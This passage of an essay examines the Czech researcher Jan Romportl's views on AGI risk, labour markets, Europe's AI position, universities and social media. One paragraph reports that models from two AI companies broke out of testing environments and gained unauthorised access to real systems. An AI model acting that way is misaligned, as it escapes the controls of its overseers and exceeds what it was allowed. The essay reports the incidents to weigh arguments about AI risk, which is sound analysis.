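A pause is less drastic and has become a political issue. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune reported. Romportl is not known to have commented on a pause in 2018 or later. His demand that AI remain a tool would limit what people may build, but wouldn't require them to stop building. Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at a Prague ethics centre, rejected both a ban and a suspension in 2023 as "too crude a measure" (Institute of Philosophy, Czech Academy of Sciences' *AI is why we should NOT set aside human judgement* (2023)).

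### Czech disagreement

Several Czech researchers see the danger differently, though none of them was replying to Romportl.

Černý and Wiedermann wrote their paper soon after ChatGPT appeared, and a conference series on physics teaching published it. They criticise "technopessimists", including Bostrom, Tegmark and Ord, all of whom Romportl draws on. They argue that these writers present an unknown route to AGI as if it were known. They also think that stories about evil AI are really about stupid AI. For example, a superintelligence told to make everyone happy fails to see that drugging all of humanity is a bad idea.

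If Romportl is right that intelligence and values are independent, the second objection fails, because a system could understand that people would hate the plan and carry it out anyway. The headline of his iDNES interview is a warning about a "psychopathic AI", and the term fits because a psychopath may understand other people's feelings without caring about them.

The two authors also wrote that a language model could not suddenly decide to attack bank accounts in secret, and that worrying about superintelligence was like worrying that a colony on Mars might want independence. Their confidence now looks misplaced. Fortune reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. These incidents don't show that the models were seeking power. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders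 fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reported that security experts took them as a reason for tighter oversight instead of panic.

In the Reflex interview, from August 2018, Mařík did not expect human-level AI in his lifetime. He thought an artificial mind that could fully replace a human one was probably unrealistic for many centuries, partly because chips could not keep shrinking forever and partly because he believed that consciousness depends on living matter. He still wanted humanity to stop in time and decide how much autonomy to allow machines, especially weapons. Two months earlier, Romportl, who took AGI far more seriously, had responded to the idea of a ban by saying that we had to continue.

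Neither of Mařík's obstacles rules out the danger Romportl describes. Companies have kept improving AI by using far more chips, and a system doesn't need feelings to pursue a harmful goal.

Pěchouček's disagreement is harder to answer. Goldbergerová reported that he is not afraid of an AI takeover and thinks the biggest danger is that a person "gradually loses his ability to make decisions for himself". He told E15 (2026) that when people used to ask whether AI could devour humanity, he said no, because people could do that themselves. He was thinking of new viruses, major wars and dangerous dictators, and he now says that all of them have come.

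The loss he fears could happen even if researchers solved alignment. An AI that gave honest and helpful advice would still weaken people's judgement if they stopped deciding anything without it. Each step would be voluntary, and perhaps no one would notice when control passed to the machines. Keeping AI as a tool, as Romportl recommends, would not prevent this, because people can become dependent on a tool.

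## What he expects and wants for work, Europe and education

Romportl expects AI to disrupt ordinary life well before anyone loses control of it. In August 2026 he told e15 that he expected large shocks to the labour market within three years, and he called freelancers the canary in the mine. In the free part of the interview, he doesn't explain why freelancers would suffer first or how large the shocks would be.

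### Freelancers

One plausible reason is that a client can stop giving a freelancer work overnight, while an employer has to give notice and often pay severance. Work that AI can do would then probably disappear from the freelance market first.

Figures from Poland partly fit this. Rzeczpospolita's *AI przejmuje proste zlecenia. Freelancer częściej zarabia na wideo i programowaniu* (2026) describes almost 125,000 contracts that freelancers settled through the platform Useme in the year to September 2026. The number of translation contracts fell by 14% and the number of copywriting contracts by 12%. But the median copywriting contract was worth over 22% more than a year earlier, and the number of video contracts grew by more than two thirds. Useme's head, Przemysław Głośny, said clients now give simple jobs to AI, while experienced writers take on large projects that used to need several people.

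Programmers settled almost 60% more contracts. Głośny linked the rise to software companies cutting staff, especially the reserve programmers they used to keep between projects, many of whom became freelancers. Freelance work would therefore have been a misleading early warning sign for programming, because it boomed while regular jobs were disappearing.

### Hiring and dismissals

Czech technology firms have mostly stopped hiring, and relatively few have dismissed people. The best evidence is in Brejlová's *Firmy v Česku už kvůli AI nenabírají, nebo rovnou propouštějí*, which reports that an association of software agencies asked eleven of its members about AI and staffing. Some had already dismissed people whose work AI had taken over, but only 13 full-time jobs were cut in total, mostly junior developers' jobs. Others were deliberately leaving posts empty.

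A larger analysis by the investment fund Miton found that nine in ten of the bigger Czech technology firms did not enlarge their developer teams in 2025. Just under a third shrank, nearly always because people left and nobody replaced them. Only 14 of 320 firms lost many people in a single month. Technology workers who left a job in 2025 were 8% less likely to have a new employer within three months than those who left in 2018 and 2019.

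Some companies have announced large layoffs. Mews, a hotel software company, said it would cut about 15% of its 1,350 employees and gave AI as the reason. Brejlová warns that AI can also be an excuse for a company that is doing badly.

The pattern is similar outside technology. Matějková's *Mladí se bojí o uplatnění na trhu práce ještě více než padesátníci* (2026) reports that Czech firms in general were limiting recruitment, especially of the youngest workers, without dismissing people on a large scale. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), reports that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since 2024, but that overall employment data show no large-scale job losses.

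A hiring freeze is easy to overlook because it mainly hurts people without jobs. It fits the early stage of Romportl's forecast, but it is not yet a large shock. The Czech Republic also has too few workers. Tomáš Ervín Dombrovský, an analyst at the job-portal company Alma Career, argued that AI would raise productivity too slowly to offset the fall in the working-age population he expected in about ten years. He and Romportl could both be right, since a shortage of nurses in the 2030s would not help a translator who runs out of work in 2028.

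### The most intelligent third

According to the summary of the e15 interview, the most intelligent third of the population will benefit most from the productivity AI brings. The wording is the newspaper's, and Romportl's argument for this claim is behind the paywall.

Evidence from earlier AI tools suggests the opposite. When the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer-support workers who received suggested replies from AI, the least experienced workers improved most, because the suggestions gave them knowledge the best workers already had. AI agents may have a different effect, because somebody has to decide what they should do, divide up the work and notice when a convincing result is wrong. People who are good at this could do the work of a whole team. The Polish copywriters who took over larger projects are consistent with this, although they had more experience,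 which is not the same as more intelligence.

The advantage could also be brief. If AGI in Romportl's strict sense arrives this decade, as he expects, it will outperform the most intelligent third as well. His claim therefore makes most sense for the few years before AGI. After that, income might depend much more on who owns the AI.

### Europe's weaknesses

In March 2025, Romportl argued, as Technický týdeník reported, that whoever controls foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other AI products are built) and distribution channels, and has enough computing power, will control AGI. Whoever controls AGI will have an enormous economic and geopolitical advantage. He said the European Union had no foundation models, distribution channels, social network of its own or computing resources, and that AGI was therefore very distant for it.

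He still thought that the EU could excel in at least two areas, AI for health care and AI for the defence industry. The newspaper doesn't give his reasons. Governments are major customers in both areas and have reason to prefer European suppliers, since they care who holds patients' records and who can switch off a weapon. But his own definition of AGI makes this a weak long-term plan. If AGI can achieve any goal better than a human, its owner could also enter medicine and defence, and a European specialist would need access to AGI to keep up.

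Romportl partly blamed attitudes, describing the Czechs as a nation of tired grant critics who rely on subsidies. He asked why graduates preferred a comfortable corporate job to founding a startup, and why university scientists wrote grant applications instead of boldly seeking investment.

A lack of founders is probably not the main problem, since speakers at the same association's 2026 conference said Europe had about as many AI startups as the United States but attracted only 11% of the world's AI capital, against 77% for the US (Technický týdeník). Laws matter too. In May 2026 the Czech Technical University's news site reported that the Czech Republic had long lagged in startup rankings, even within Europe, and that its government was preparing a startup law modelled on a Spanish reform.

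### The investment figures

The report of Romportl's talk also included figures for investment in AI companies in 2024. The table compares them with private investment that year, calculated from Stanford HAI's 2025 totals and growth rates.

| Region | Reported with the talk | Stanford HAI |
|---|---|---|
| United States | about $120 billion | about $110 billion |
| China | more than $500 billion | about $9 billion |
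| EU (Stanford HAI: all of Europe) | a few billion dollars | about $20 billion |

The American figures agree well, but the Chinese one cannot be right. Stanford HAI puts total worldwide corporate investment in AI in 2024, including takeovers and share offerings, at $253 billion, about half of what the newspaper gave for China alone.

Private investment understates what China spends, because the state also runs large investment funds. These put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Even if the funds had spent all of it in 2024, China's total would have been below $200 billion.

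CNN Prima News printed the same number, but it isn't an independent source. The mistake may not be Romportl's, because both outlets credit him and the association with a separate set of figures on AI infrastructure but name no source for the figures on companies. Two months earlier, $500 billion had been in the news as the upper limit of Stargate, an American data-centre project. Somebody may have confused the two figures, though this is only a guess.

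The correction matters for Europe because, if China had spent $500 billion, its success would suggest that Europe had no chance without a similar sum. The Next Web (2026) reported that the US invested 23 times more private money in AI than China in 2025, yet US models led by less than three percentage points. Europe attracted more private AI investment than China that year, $20.9 billion against $12.4 billion, so money alone does not explain why China has strong foundation models and Europe has so few.

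### The case for Europe

Romportl exaggerated when he said the EU had no foundation models or computing resources. The French company Mistral had been releasing language models since 2023, and Charles University in Prague was coordinating a European project to build open ones. But he was right about the scale of the gap. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China, with South Korea third at 5.

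Open-weight models are the best reason to doubt that Europe must own a leading AI developer. Anyone can download such a model, adapt it and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't switch it off. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 this way, and in February 2025, a month before Romportl's talk, R1 briefly matched the best American model. If developers keep publishing models this good, Europe can use nearly the best AI without building it. But developers could stop publishing just as their models became powerful enough to give them the advantage Romportl describes.

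Europe is also acquiring more computing power. Its supercomputer JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), though the ranking measures scientific calculation, not AI training. A larger plan is to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips. Stan (2026) explains in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that together they would more than double the EU's computing power for AI.

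The plan responds to Romportl's diagnosis but also supports it. Stan writes that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion is committed and that the chips will come from America. The European Commission wants the sites to operate by mid-2028 (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). If AGI arrives by 2030, Europe would have less than three years to use them before then. Europe has one advantage that Romportl's list leaves out. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips.

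Some critics question the goal itself. The Polish foreign-policy institute PISM objects in *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU* (2026) that the EU's strategy largely copies the American one, with its emphasis on computing infrastructure and AGI. In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) share Romportl's worry that a few non-European companies control everything from computing power to finished products. They propose AI that serves the public and are wary of treating AI development as a race between two superpowers.

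### Competing and warning

In the March 2025 talk, Romportl told his audience to stop discussing which model writes the best emails and start discussing how to get access to AGI. In the same year he told POSITIV Business & Style that AGI without human goals and values was the greatest risk from AI. His call for access seems odd, given that AGI might destroy civilisation.

The two positions are consistent if AGI is coming whatever Europe does. Europe would then face the danger anyway, and by staying out it would only lose the benefits and any say in how others build and use AGI. If Europe bought or negotiated access instead of building AGI itself, it also would not add another competitor to the race. His later warning that AI could make a totalitarian regime permanent gives democracies a further reason not to fall behind.

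This reconciliation works for the danger of AI in the wrong hands, but much less well for misaligned AI. When Romportl argues about Europe, he assumes that whoever has the models, channels and computing power will control AGI, but when he argues about values, he says that developers might not control it at all. If a misaligned AGI would probably destroy humanity, a contract giving Europe access to it would not protect anyone.

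The pursuit of access can also turn into competition. If Europe spends tens of billions of euros to avoid depending on American companies, those companies have a reason to move faster, which leaves less time for alignment research. Romportl could reduce this tension by arguing that access should be conditional on safety, or by proposing alignment as a third area in which Europe could excel, but he is not known to have done either.

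### Universities

Romportl had already complained about grants in his 2020 essay, which mocked "tired" grant-hunting at universities and the habit of collecting publications to score points in the national register of research results. In that essay he wanted academics to turn to good teaching and "saving humanity". In 2025 he instead wanted scientists to look for investors, who expect a return within years and would rarely get one from preventing a catastrophe in the next century.

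Romportl's main demand in the essay was that every university openly make the future of humanity its most important goal. He predicted that some Czech academics would tap their foreheads at such a goal and others would call it pompous. He argued that Czech universities, to be ready for the task, would have to end tribal disputes between departments and stop weak research that continued only out of habit.

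He also wanted broad education in rationality and the open society instead of training that produces "fachidiots", people blind to everything outside their own field. For rationality he referred readers to LessWrong, an online forum about how to reason better, where the word roughly means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that achieve one's goals. Even a law student trained this way would ask how likely an engineered pandemic is and what would change that estimate.

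The case for breadth is good because existential risks span subjects. To judge the danger from an engineered virus, someone has to understand biology, probability and politics. But developing the vaccine also takes specialists, and nobody can teach students to combine fields that no one knows deeply.

The single main goal is harder to defend. Somebody would have to decide which research serves humanity's future, and scholars often can't tell in advance. Number theory seemed useless for centuries before it became the basis of modern encryption. Romportl also called for closing weak research but did not provide a fair way to recognise it. His ideal of an open society suggests a more modest version, in which every student learns about existential risks but the university does not measure all its work against them.

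### Social media and children

Romportl attributes the power of social media to its business model. Platforms sell their users' attention to advertisers, so their algorithms choose whatever keeps people watching longest. In the interview with POSITIV Business & Style, he called this an unequal fight that people are bound to lose, and said it was even worse that adults expose children to it.

"Bound to lose" is too strong, since Romportl himself tries to stay off social media. His point is more convincing about people already using an app, when one tired person is up against a system trained on the behaviour of millions. Keeping the app off a child's phone is easier than getting the child to put the phone down. But a parent who does this alone may isolate the child from friends who all use the app, which is a reason for schools or governments to act rather than each family separately.

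Romportl's own response is Elin.ai, which sells an app that, according to e15, helps people cope with anxiety, mental pressure and overload from social networks. The app becomes more attractive the more hopeless it seems to resist these platforms, and in the magazine interview he offered no evidence that it works. If the human mind really cannot withstand the platforms, helping teenagers cope treats the symptoms but leaves the platforms with the same incentive to hold their attention.

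His views on social media also complicate his advice to Europe. He listed the lack of a European social network as a weakness, but one funded by advertising would have the same incentive as existing networks to manipulate its users. It would give Europe a distribution channel for AI but would be no safer for his children.
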